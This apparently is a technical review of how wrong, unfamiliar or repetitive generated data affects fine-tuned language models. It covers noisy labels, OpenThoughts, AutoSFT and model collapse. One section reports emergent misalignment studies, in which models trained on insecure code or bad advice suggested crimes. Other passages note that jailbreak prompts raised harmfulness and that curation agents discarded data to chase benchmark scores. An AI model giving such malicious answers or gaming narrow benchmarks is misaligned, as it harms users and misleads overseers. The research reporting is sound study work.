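When 20% of the training answers were wrong, scores fell by between 0.1 and 7.1 points. At 40%, Qwen2 judged reviews little better than chance, although most labels were still correct. The calculation above is therefore too optimistic for real models, which do not fit the frequencies exactly and may memorise individual mistakes. Some individual results are also doubtful. Llama-2 answered questions far better with 40% wrong answers than with 30%, which suggests that results vary widely between training runs.

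Typing and grammar mistakes in the prompts mostly made no difference, as expected when the loss covers only the response. All but one of the scores stayed within three points of the result with clean data. The researchers did not misspell any responses, so the result does not extend to sloppy answers.

Losses this small at low error rates may also help explain why filtering did not help in some experiments, such as those behind the OpenThoughts reasoning dataset. Wrong answers also carry risks besides lower task scores.

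### Harmful behaviour outside the task

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named the effect emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary wrong advice can produce it too.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each request it wrote a correct reply, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of replies and asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on the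 correct replies did not become misaligned. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns during pretraining to write as many kinds of character. Writing as a malicious one makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss on bad training examples. Training therefore strengthens that character, which also makes the model more likely to say other things the character would say.

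When the training data mixed correct and wrong replies, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% was insecure. The feature was already more active with 5% wrong replies, when the models still scored zero on the misalignment questions.

Ouyang and colleagues found higher thresholds. When 90% of the training data contained subtle errors, their models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 39% of the time after finance training and 47% after law training. At 75%, the rates fell to 5% and zero, and no model gave harmful answers when at least half of its data was correct. The coding models gave none at any share of errors. The paper can't settle the disagreement over health, because the figures in its table of harmful answers for health are identical to those for finance.

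A score of zero on a test like this may also be misleading, because the model may still give misaligned answers when the context resembles its bad training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with harmless examples, then asked the usual questions under a system prompt about coding. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, nearly as often as with 90% (25.0%). For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

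Another reason the share of bad data is a poor guide is that some bad examples do much more harm than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the bad examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. The format of the examples also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment fell significantly when the researchers switched the training data between an advice format and a coding format without changing the content.

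It is unclear how far these findings apply to accidental errors. Wang and colleagues instructed their generator to give wrong answers, so the bad replies had something in common that a malicious character would explain, unlike the arithmetic slips in Alpaca. When the same researchers fine-tuned models on human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. I would guess that emergent misalignment is a minor risk for a dataset with scattered mistakes and a more serious one for a dataset with a lot of confidently bad medical or legal advice. Nobody seems to have tested this on a generator's accidental errors.

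Wang and colleagues easily reversed the effect in the cases they tried. Training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment rate of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. The researchers advise developers to put the most effort into checking data used near the end of training.

### Correct answers the model did not already know

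Fine-tuning a model on only correct answers can still make it less truthful. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on factual questions with correct answers and varied how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than examples that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it began to give more wrong answers about things it had known before. Stopping training early or removing the unfamiliar examples limited the harm.

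Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, and Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in newer ones. They asked a model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

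Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that such training makes a model less accurate mainly because similar facts interfere with each other. They made up place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and trained the model to assign each one to a country. In a second version, the places had random codes for names. The model learned both sets perfectly. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the realistic names and by at most 4 after training on the codes. A popular explanation is that such training teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. If that were the main cause, the codes should have done similar damage, because they too taught the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places.

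In their account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similarly the model represents the two names. They tested this with names that mixed real fragments and code. At 10,000 facts, the accuracy loss rose from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more realistic.

They reduced the damage by adding a second term to the loss:

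$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a frozen copy saved after one pass through the known facts. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty cut the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. A simpler remedy, from *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is to add a small number of known facts late in training.

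The effect is smaller in ordinary instruction data, where few examples are meant to teach facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it had started. Some of this decline may come from Alpaca's false answers rather than its unfamiliar ones.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, tried to remove examples unfamiliar to the model before fine-tuning it. Their filter, NOVA, has the model answer each instruction several times. An example scores higher on familiarity when those answers are more consistent with one another and when more of them mean the same as the response in the dataset. A separate model, trained on 3,751 expert-labelled examples, rates general quality. NOVA averages the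 familiarity and quality rankings and keeps the top few per cent of examples.

Si and colleagues tested the parts separately on a version of Alpaca with responses written by GPT-4, using Meta's LLaMA-3-8B as the student. The table shows the factual accuracy of biographies the student wrote and its score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model handles general requests.

| Training data | Factual accuracy | MT-Bench |
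|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by quality only | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by familiarity only | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by both | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Selecting for familiarity alone produced the most truthful model but by far the worst assistant. The examples a model can already answer are presumably often simple, so they teach it little about handling difficult requests. Combining the rankings kept most of the gain in accuracy with almost no loss on MT-Bench.

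Avoiding unfamiliar facts may not account for all of that gain. Training on the 5% of the original Alpaca data that NOVA selected raised factual accuracy from 42.4 to 50.3, but three other filters that ignore familiarity raised it to about 48, so much of the improvement may come from training on fewer examples. NOVA would also remove many false answers, because they disagree with the student's own. For example, if the student correctly calculates the mean of five numbers as 6.8, NOVA would remove a response that gives 6.4. But it would keep a false answer if the student made the same error.

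A reviewer who checks every answer against a reliable source will approve all the unfamiliar facts, because they are true. Whether a fact is unfamiliar also depends on the model being trained. The publisher of a dataset can correct a false answer once for everybody, but each developer who trains a different model on the data would have to filter out unfamiliar facts again.

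## Judging data by the trained model's scores in OpenThoughts and AutoSFT

A developer can compare two versions of a dataset without reading either one, by training the same model on each and seeing which trained model scores higher. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, ran more than 1,000 such experiments to build OpenThoughts3, a collection of 1.2 million worked answers to maths, programming and science questions. They found that removing answers that looked wrong brought no significant benefit, so they stopped doing it.

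The OpenThoughts pipeline has six steps: find sources of questions, mix the sources, filter the questions, remove duplicates and collect several answers to each question, filter the answers, and choose the teacher. OpenThoughts tested different options at each step, keeping the rest of the pipeline fixed. For every option, it produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged the model's scores on eight maths, coding and science benchmarks. The best option was generally carried forward to the next step. Until the last step, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, whose answers include a reasoning trace, the long working written out before the final answer.

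### Filtering the answers

For the filtering experiment, Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers in each subject, 16 per question. They applied each filter separately and drew 31,600 answers from those the filter kept. For comparison, they also trained on a random 31,600 answers and on all 63,200. The table shows the average score on all eight benchmarks after training on each subject's data.

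| Answers kept | Code data | Maths data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Those giving the most common result | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Those GPT-4o-mini judged correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Those a simple text classifier preferred | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| The 8 shortest per question | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| The 8 longest per question | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
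| Those only in English | 40.6 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| Those without very long paragraphs | 30.3 | 38.0 | 35.9 |
| Those containing marked Python code | 41.7 | – | – |

Only two of the filters test for correctness, and both use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In one, GPT-4o-mini compares the 16 answers to a question and selects those that give the most common result. In the other, it judges whether a single answer is correct.

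No filter clearly beat training on everything, but that baseline had twice as much data, so the random half is a fairer comparison. The two correctness filters scored 1.5 and 0.9 points higher than the random half for code, but between 0.6 and 1.6 points lower for maths and science. The loss was larger on the maths benchmarks alone, where training on the random half of the maths data gave a score of 64.8, compared with 62.3 for selecting the most common results and 61.4 for GPT-4o-mini's selection.

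Small differences in the table mean little, because the standard errors are about half a point and repeating the whole experiment would probably change the scores by more than that. In the previous step, Guha and colleagues had trained models on other unfiltered sets of 31,600 answers, made in almost the same way. Those models scored 41.3 for code, 1.5 points above the random half for code in the table, and 40.1 for maths, 1.5 points below the one for maths. The score for the random half of the code data may have been low by chance, since keeping the shortest answers and keeping the longest both seemed to improve on it.

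The experiment is good evidence that these two checks did not help, but much weaker evidence that correctness does not matter. GPT-4o-mini is considerably worse at hard maths than DeepSeek-R1, so it must have approved some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, though benchmark scores can't show how many of each.

Guha and colleagues kept all the answers they had generated because no filter gave better results than using all of them. An earlier release, OpenThoughts-114K, had removed maths answers that did not match a known result and programs that failed their tests.

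### Choosing the questions and the teacher

Other steps had larger effects. The next table gives the gain in average score at each step, in points.

| Step | Comparison | Code | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Best source against the median one | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Mixing sources | Best mix against 16 sources | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Filtering questions | Best filter against a random choice | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
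| Filtering answers | Best filter against a random half | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B against DeepSeek-R1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The gap between the best and worst sources of programming questions was 17.2 points. The best mixes used only one or two sources. To filter maths and science questions, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each one and kept those with the longest answers. For code, they kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. Scores rose even though both methods favour difficult questions, which presumably draw more wrong answers from the teacher.

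QwQ-32B was the best teacher in all three subjects, although it scores lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the benchmarks. The final model, OpenThinker3-7B, combined these choices and scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, a hard school maths contest. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on its own data scored 38%.

In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) extended the project to models that carry out a task over many turns by running commands and reading the results. For each option they compared, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 recorded runs. Across 95 ways of producing tasks, scores on a sample of real software bugs ranged from zero to 32%. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five models they tried as teachers, but the students trained on its runs scored lowest. They averaged 11.9 on three benchmarks, against 18.2 for students of the weaker GLM-4.7.

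Raoof and colleagues also filtered the recorded runs. Keeping only runs with at least five turns gave an average score of 19.9. Removing runs that hit a time limit gave 18.4, and removing runs by subordinate agents gave 17.1. Longer runs still had an advantage when the researchers equalised the amount of text. None of these filters checks whether the agent completed its task, although a run that hits a time limit has often failed.

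The wording of a response can also change scores when correctness hardly varies. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, used several teachers and prompts to produce different answers to the same 1,000 training questions. They gave the teachers the correct results and up to three attempts, so most of the answers should have been right. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 33.9% and 45.7% on API-Bank, a test of using software tools, depending on which set of answers it trained on. The gap was under two points on two sets of maths problems.

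Ren and colleagues think a model learns best from answers that resemble its own. To test this, they showed the student model an example of its own writing, then measured how probable each style was for it. Choosing the style by this measure gave an average score of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for all the styles. The gain is modest, but familiarity might help explain why the strongest model is not always the best teacher. Filtering for correctness cannot remove differences in familiarity.

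### Stricter and looser tests for code

Programs are easier to check than most responses, because a computer can run them. But when a language model writes the tests too, the tests may be wrong. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, varied the tests and measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, solutions and tests. The researchers kept a solution $s$ if it passed a large enough share of its tests $T$:

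$$\frac{\text{number of tests in } T \text{ that } s \text{ passes}}{\text{number of tests in } T} \geq \tau$$

Most pipelines set the threshold $\tau$ to 1, so they reject any solution that fails even one test. Every training set had 70,000 generated examples, so differences in size can't explain the results. The researchers trained each model three times and averaged the scores, which makes their comparisons more reliable than single runs would.

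The trained model scored higher when the tests were better. In the simplest version, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests from the problem alone. Giving it a candidate solution and the existing tests as well, and requiring it to target unusual cases, raised the trained model's score by about three points. Asking for tests that at least one of several candidate solutions would fail added one more point.

Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the score by about three points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter requirements removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems, which turned out to be valuable. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept solutions that passed at least 60% of their tests. Training on a set with 40% hard problems and 20% easy ones gave a score six points higher than training on a set with those shares reversed.

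Imperfect tests could have this effect. Suppose, for example, that a generated test is wrong 10% of the time for an easy problem and 25% of the time for a hard one, and that a wrong test always fails a correct solution. A correct solution then passes all four tests 66% of the time if the problem is easy, but only 32% if it is hard. If passing three of the four tests is enough, those figures rise to 95% and 74%.

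Lowering the threshold also lets in more wrong programs. Gureja and colleagues found that a lower threshold made the trained model worse when the tests were the simplest ones, but improved it when the tests were better. Relaxing the requirement or using an LLM judge raised scores by two to four points.

With the mix of problems held constant, models trained on solutions that passed the correctness checks scored three points higher than models trained on solutions that failed. So correct solutions were better training data here, though a strict filter could lose that benefit by removing hard problems.

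### Why removing wrong answers may not help

Hosen's study-abroad adviser and the experiments that raised the share of wrong data showed that wrong answers can do harm. Several explanations could reconcile this with the OpenThoughts result, and more than one may be true.

There is direct evidence that discarding data lowers the score. Training on all the OpenThoughts answers instead of a random half raised the score by 2.4 points for code, 0.3 for maths and 1.8 for science. A filter that discards half the answers therefore has to beat a random half by at least that much to match training on all of them. But the loss of data can't explain why the correctness filters did worse than the random half in maths and science, because the sets compared there were the same size.

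There is also good evidence for the poor-checking explanation, at least for code. When Gureja and colleagues kept the rule the same and improved only the tests, the trained model got better. So a stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might have produced a gain in the OpenThoughts experiment too.

In theory, the kind of error matters, and the experiments with random errors in the previous section offer some support for this. Suppose 12 of DeepSeek-R1's 16 answers to a question are right and the other four are all different. Keeping only the most common answer removes the four wrong ones, but they would probably have done little damage, because the right answer already outnumbered each of them. Now suppose ten answers share the same mistake and six are right. The filter removes the six right answers, so the training data for that question go from 63% wrong to 100% wrong. A majority vote therefore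 works best on scattered errors, which probably do the least damage. The OpenThoughts scores do not show how common each case was.

A reasoning trace may be useful even if it ends badly. If a mistake affects only the last 200 tokens of a 5,000-token trace, 96% of the tokens the model learns from are sound working. The closest test is Gureja and colleagues' comparison of correct and incorrect programs, which shows that wrong solutions were less useful than right ones. But a program is much shorter than most reasoning traces, and a single mistake can spoil all of it. This explanation is plausible for traces, but the evidence is indirect.

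Filters may also remove useful variety. *OpenMMReasoner* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 583,000 reasoning traces for questions about images. Without further filtering, the model averaged 55.2 on three benchmarks. Removing extremely short traces lowered the average to 54.2, and filtering by difficulty lowered it to 51.3. The researchers attribute the drops to a loss of varied answers, but they did not measure variety separately from the number of examples. Their result also does not apply to filters that remove wrong answers, because all the traces had already passed two checks of the final answer.

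Other results conflict on whether variety helps. In OpenThoughts, mixing questions from 16 sources gave lower scores than using one or two sources. Ren and colleagues combined six sets of answers to the same questions, making 6,000 examples. On API-Bank, Llama 3 scored 49.0% after training on the combination and 54.7% after training on the best set of 1,000 alone. Qwen2.5 did much better with the combination, scoring 58.4% against 46.1%. The evidence that filters do damage by removing hard problems is stronger, because Gureja and colleagues observed that filters removed these problems and separately tested the problems' value.

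Finally, the benchmarks may miss the harm. The eight in OpenThoughts consist of contest maths, programming problems and science exam questions. They penalise wrong answers, but they don't test whether a model invents visa rules or scholarships when someone asks for advice. A model could become less truthful in conversation without scoring lower on any of them, though the OpenThoughts results don't show that unfiltered answers had this effect.

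A developer with long solutions from a strong teacher and only a weak checker probably does better to keep all of them. Keeping everything would be much riskier with short factual or medical answers, because the model should learn the facts themselves and a generator may repeat the same false claim many times.

### Agents that experiment with the data

Running comparisons like those in OpenThoughts takes a lot of human work. *AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has language models do this work instead. In each round, an agent proposes a training set, a fixed program trains a model on it, and the agent uses the results to plan the next round. Training always restarts from the same base model, so only the data and the record of what happened carry over from earlier rounds.

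The researchers listed six kinds of change that a human data engineer might make. The examples here apply them to the timetable questions from the first section.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Adjust the mixture | Use fewer timetable questions and more about recipes |
| Prune | Remove questions with no timetable attached |
| Repair | Add the missing timetable and correct the answer |
| Replace responses | Keep the question and write a new answer |
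| Write new examples | Add overnight journeys, if there are too few |
| Reorder | Put the simple journeys first |

They did not show this list to the agents, and used it only to classify what the agents had done.

A single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used only one of the six. Its task was to improve Qwen3-1.7B-Base on two tests of following precise instructions, such as answering without commas. It adjusted the mixture in all 33 rounds and never edited, replaced or wrote an example. Its best result came in round nine. Logs and other output filled its context (the text a model can take into account at once), so the system had to compress the record of its work ten times.

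AutoSFT splits the work between a lead agent that makes the decisions and an executor that runs the training. This split halved the number of compressions. Four analysts each study a different aspect of the same round and propose one change: the training data, the failed test questions, the course of training, or the history of earlier rounds. A separate writer creates examples of skills that are scarce in the data. Before training starts, the lead agent has to record what it expects a change to do, so that it can't adjust its prediction afterwards.

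He and colleagues added the parts one at a time. With the analysts, the best score on the first test, IFEval, was 67.1% after 30 rounds. A single agent's best score was 60.6% after 30 rounds and 62.4% after 50. Repairing examples and replacing responses made up 55% of the changes in the run with analysts. In a separate comparison with a much larger training budget, adding the writer raised the best IFEval score from 78.2% to 81.6%, and the best score on the second test, IFBench, from 49.0% to 52.0%. On a set of Python problems, the analysts added 3.7 points.

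In the run with analysts, the model kept failing when a question told it to repeat the request before answering. One analyst traced the failures to 792 training examples that all used the same template. A reviewer checking these examples one at a time would miss the defect, because each could have been correct. The lead agent eventually added 2,752 examples with varied wording, and accuracy on this skill rose from 39% to 74%. In the run without analysts, the agent met a similar problem and added more examples of the same template, which raised accuracy from 24% to 25%.

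New data did not always raise the model's score. The writer supplied examples in three rounds for a task about odd and even syllables, and the model scored zero on it every time.

The results are promising but come from one search per configuration with one small model. When the single agent accidentally repeated its best recipe six rounds later, the scores fell by 1.5 points on IFEval and 2.5 on IFBench. The writer's gain of 2.9 points on IFBench is barely larger than that drop. The analysts' gain of 6.5 points on IFEval is more convincing. The researchers estimate that a 20-round search with the writer requires about $1,900 in model fees and 130 hours of GPU time.

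AutoSFT does check the examples it creates. A program confirms that each response follows the formal instruction, and another model reviews the meaning. If the instruction were to answer without commas, the program would accept "Sydney is the capital of Australia", so only the reviewing model could catch the factual error.

### General-purpose agents as curators

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary coding agents choose training data. The agents chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. Each agent had ten attempts and saw the benchmark scores after every one.

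| Selection | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8 |
| Random 10,000, average of ten | 31.9 |
| Random 10,000, best of ten | 32.5 |
| Two published selection methods | 33.2 and 33.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

Each agent's figure is the average of its best scores from three sessions. The best of ten attempts is partly due to luck, so the right comparison is the best random selection. All four agents beat it, though Kimi K2.5 did so by only 0.3 points.

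These agents searched narrowly, much like the single agent in AutoSFT. They mostly changed the proportions of different sources, the length limits or the random seed. Only 27% of Claude Code's attempts tried a new type of strategy. Giving it a list of possible strategies raised this to 43% but did not improve its best score.

Requiring the agent to adapt a published method on every attempt had a larger effect. The share of attempts that used a new type of strategy rose to 67%. The best score reached 34.9, but the average over sessions was only 34.0 and the worst session reached 32.6. A different rule, which made the agent cite evidence from its own earlier results, lowered the average to 32.9.

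The best strategy kept examples with a high loss, on the theory that the model had the most to learn from them, but discarded those with the highest loss as probable noise. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had used a similar signal to look for errors in Alpaca, with limited success. The strategy improved scores in Kang and colleagues' benchmark, but the benchmark does not show how many of the discarded examples were wrong.

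### What the scores leave out

Some defects are too small to show up in a benchmark score. Suppose a dataset contains 100 answers with the same false rule about Australian healthcare. Most benchmarks have no question on the subject. If a 500-question test had one, a wrong answer would lower the score by 0.2 points, which is less than the 1.5-point difference between scores from the same recipe in AutoSFT. An agent that relies on the scores would have no reason to remove those answers.

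Selection can also remove data that teaches skills the tests do not measure. In one session, Claude Code left out all the text-only conversations on its first attempt, put 500 of them back on its third, and dropped them again when the score fell. That makes sense if the only goal is to do well on eight tests of image understanding, but the resulting model might be worse at ordinary conversation, and these scores would not show it. Harmful behaviour outside the task, such as the criminal suggestions from models trained on bad car-maintenance advice, could go unnoticed for the same reason.

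A score also applies only to the model that produced it. Ren and colleagues found that the best response style changed with the model and the task, so a dataset that an agent has tuned for one small model may suit another less well.

Kang and colleagues warn that agents may amplify biases, remove examples of under-represented groups or aim too narrowly at the benchmarks. They recommend keeping some benchmarks hidden from the agent and having people or programs review the chosen data before anyone uses it. Guha and colleagues kept four benchmarks aside until their experiments were over, and OpenThinker3-7B did well on most of them. Hidden benchmarks can reveal that a dataset suits only the benchmarks used to choose it, but a false claim in the data that no benchmark covers will remain until someone checks the examples.

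## Using several models to make the data more varied

A model that keeps writing about lighthouses and timetables produces a narrow dataset even if every example is correct. One remedy is to have several models write the data, on the assumption that models from different developers have different tendencies. Adding models seems to make the wording more varied, but it has less effect on the range of ideas, and giving one model more varied prompts can work better.

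### Measuring diversity

The simplest measures count repeated wording. Distinct-$n$ is the share of a dataset's $n$-word sequences that differ from one another:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

Self-BLEU compares each response with the others and scores how many short word sequences they share, so a high score means a repetitive dataset.

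Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity between two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Researchers subtract the similarity from 1 to get a distance, then average the distances over many pairs of texts.

Coverage measures how many of the tasks or subjects that the data should include appear in it. This requires a reference list, such as the themes in a collection of human writing.

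These measures can rank the same two datasets in opposite orders. In the table, the embedding distances are invented, and Distinct-2 counts only word pairs within a sentence.

| Instructions | Distinct-2 | Average embedding distance | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How long does the trip take", "What is the full journey time", "Find the total duration of travel" | 15/15 = 1.00 | 0.10 | 1 |
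| "Write a short note about tax", "Write a short note about grief", "Write a short note about bread" | 7/15 = 0.47 | 0.60 | 3 |

The first set contains three requests for the same thing, although no pair of words repeats. A developer who filtered by Distinct-2 would keep it and discard the second set, which contains a wider range of requests.

Two measures based on the same embeddings can also give conflicting results. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write metaphors about 12 topics. Time was the least varied topic when measured by average similarity within each model's responses, but one of the two most varied when measured by the number of independent directions in which the embeddings spread out. Most of the responses compared time to a river, so their embeddings lay close together, but the small differences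 between them pointed in many directions.

### Repeated training and a single round

Much of the worry about diversity comes from research on model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines collapse as the decline in a model's output when developers repeatedly train it on text from its own earlier versions instead of fresh human data.

When models are trained on other models' outputs, rare examples tend to disappear first. Suppose a model writes a recipe for an unusual dish 1% of the time. If it writes 100 recipes, the chance that none of them is for that dish is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A second model trained only on those 100 recipes may then never write the dish, in which case a third model trained on the second's output can't learn it either. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes each round as starting from a slightly thinner tail than the one before. Low-temperature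 sampling speeds this up because it removes unlikely outputs from the data. In theory, repeating this loop with no real data ends with a model that produces only one output.

Experiments with language models show a milder version. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) summarises a study in which, with every cycle of fine-tuning, vocabulary shrank, sentence structures became more uniform and embeddings drew closer together, even when overall performance looked good. *No Model Required* (2026) cites earlier work which found that sentence structure loses variety fastest and that creative tasks are affected most.

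Researchers disagree about whether keeping human data alongside generated data prevents model collapse. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, cite one paper in which adding generated data to the original human data avoided collapse, and another in which even 1% of generated data could cause it. Researchers probably disagree partly because they have used "model collapse" to mean several things, including higher loss and lower variety.

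In most fine-tuning, a developer trains a student model only once on data from another model, often a stronger one. The student may pick up the generator's narrow habits, but no later model amplifies them. So the results of long loops probably overstate the danger to any one project. They are more relevant to the field as a whole, because projects form chains, such as the one from DeepSeek's models through NVIDIA's data to Motif 3.

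### Does more varied data train a better model?

Zhu and colleagues tested a single round by making seven versions of two generated datasets, from least to most varied. In the first dataset, which contained questions about long texts, they lowered diversity by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others. In the second, which contained five-sentence stories, they changed the number of topics the generator could use. They fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the data, then measured each model's loss on human-written examples it had not seen.

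In the main experiment, loss fell as the data became more varied. But every model trained on generated data did worse than one trained on human data, even when the generated stories had a higher Distinct-5 score than the human ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in the kind of text. The generated stories differed in length from the human ones, and by a standard measure of the distance between distributions, they were hundreds of times further from human data than the generated questions were.

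This measure favours imitation, as did the similarity scores for Hosen's study-abroad adviser. A model trained on longer stories will predict short human stories less well, even if the stories it writes are no worse. The experiment therefore shows that variety does not make up for generated data being unlike the target, but it can't show that training on that data would produce a worse assistant.

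Variety also had less consistent effects in follow-up experiments with datasets of different sizes. On the question task, the smallest model got worse as diversity rose, and the 1-billion-parameter model improved and then declined. Zhu and colleagues think that small models already handle long texts poorly and have more trouble fitting varied data. Adding generated questions to about 2,200 human-written ones generally improved the models, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again once about 80% of the data was generated. Adding generated stories to 2,000 human-written ones gradually made the models worse.

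### One source or four

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared data written by one language model with data written by several. They started from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 human-written instruction-response pairs, and had language models write new responses to the prompts. A Llama 3.1 model wrote all the responses in the single-source version, and three models from other developers joined it in writing the multi-source version.

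They did this with small generators (5 to 15 billion parameters), medium ones (50 to 150 billion) and large ones (over 400 billion, or commercial models of undisclosed size). The students were the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The table shows the students' perplexity on human-written answers (how poorly they predicted the text, so lower is better), the harmfulness of their replies to disguised dangerous requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and how strongly they preferred their own model's summaries to others.

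| Student | Training responses | Perplexity on human text | Harmfulness | Preference for own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 2.46 | 0.258 |
| | One small model | 11.04 | 3.54 | 0.193 |
| | Four small models | 6.88 | 3.31 | 0.159 |
| | Human | 4.34 | 3.24 | −0.013 |
| 70B | No fine-tuning | 5.94 | 1.56 | 0.238 |
| | One small model | 6.88 | 3.39 | 0.122 |
| | Four small models | 5.11 | 2.51 | 0.115 |
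| | One medium model | 5.86 | 1.84 | 0.179 |
| | Four medium models | 4.42 | 2.10 | 0.126 |
| | One large model | 5.71 | 2.13 | 0.149 |
| | Four large models | 4.86 | 2.94 | 0.122 |
| | Human | 3.68 | 2.96 | 0.060 |

Students trained on text from four models were consistently better at predicting human text than students trained on text from one, but they did not always write more varied text. Schaffelder and Gatt measured word overlap between responses on a scale where 100 means no overlap. With large generators, the 70B student scored 61.7 after training on four sources and 57.2 after training on one. But the 8B student scored 53.0 with four and 53.7 with one, and even human data lowered its score from 55.1 to 52.1. Average embedding distance hardly changed in any condition, and none of the differences was significant. So using several sources may have changed the larger student's wording,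 but there is no sign that it changed the range of meanings.

The design also leaves the cause unclear, because the single source was always a Llama model. The 8B student of "one small model" and the 70B student of "one medium model" were each learning from their own output. A single outside teacher might be enough to improve their results. Training the same students on Qwen's responses alone would help settle this. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from that of mixing different styles.

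Safety followed a different pattern. Every version of the data made both students more likely to answer dangerous requests disguised with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. Using four source models instead of one reduced this effect when the generators were small, but increased it when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models each have consistent safety behavior, and that mixing them gives the student conflicting signals. This explanation is plausible but untested. A Llama model judged how harmful the answers were, and the researchers did not check its scores against human ratings.

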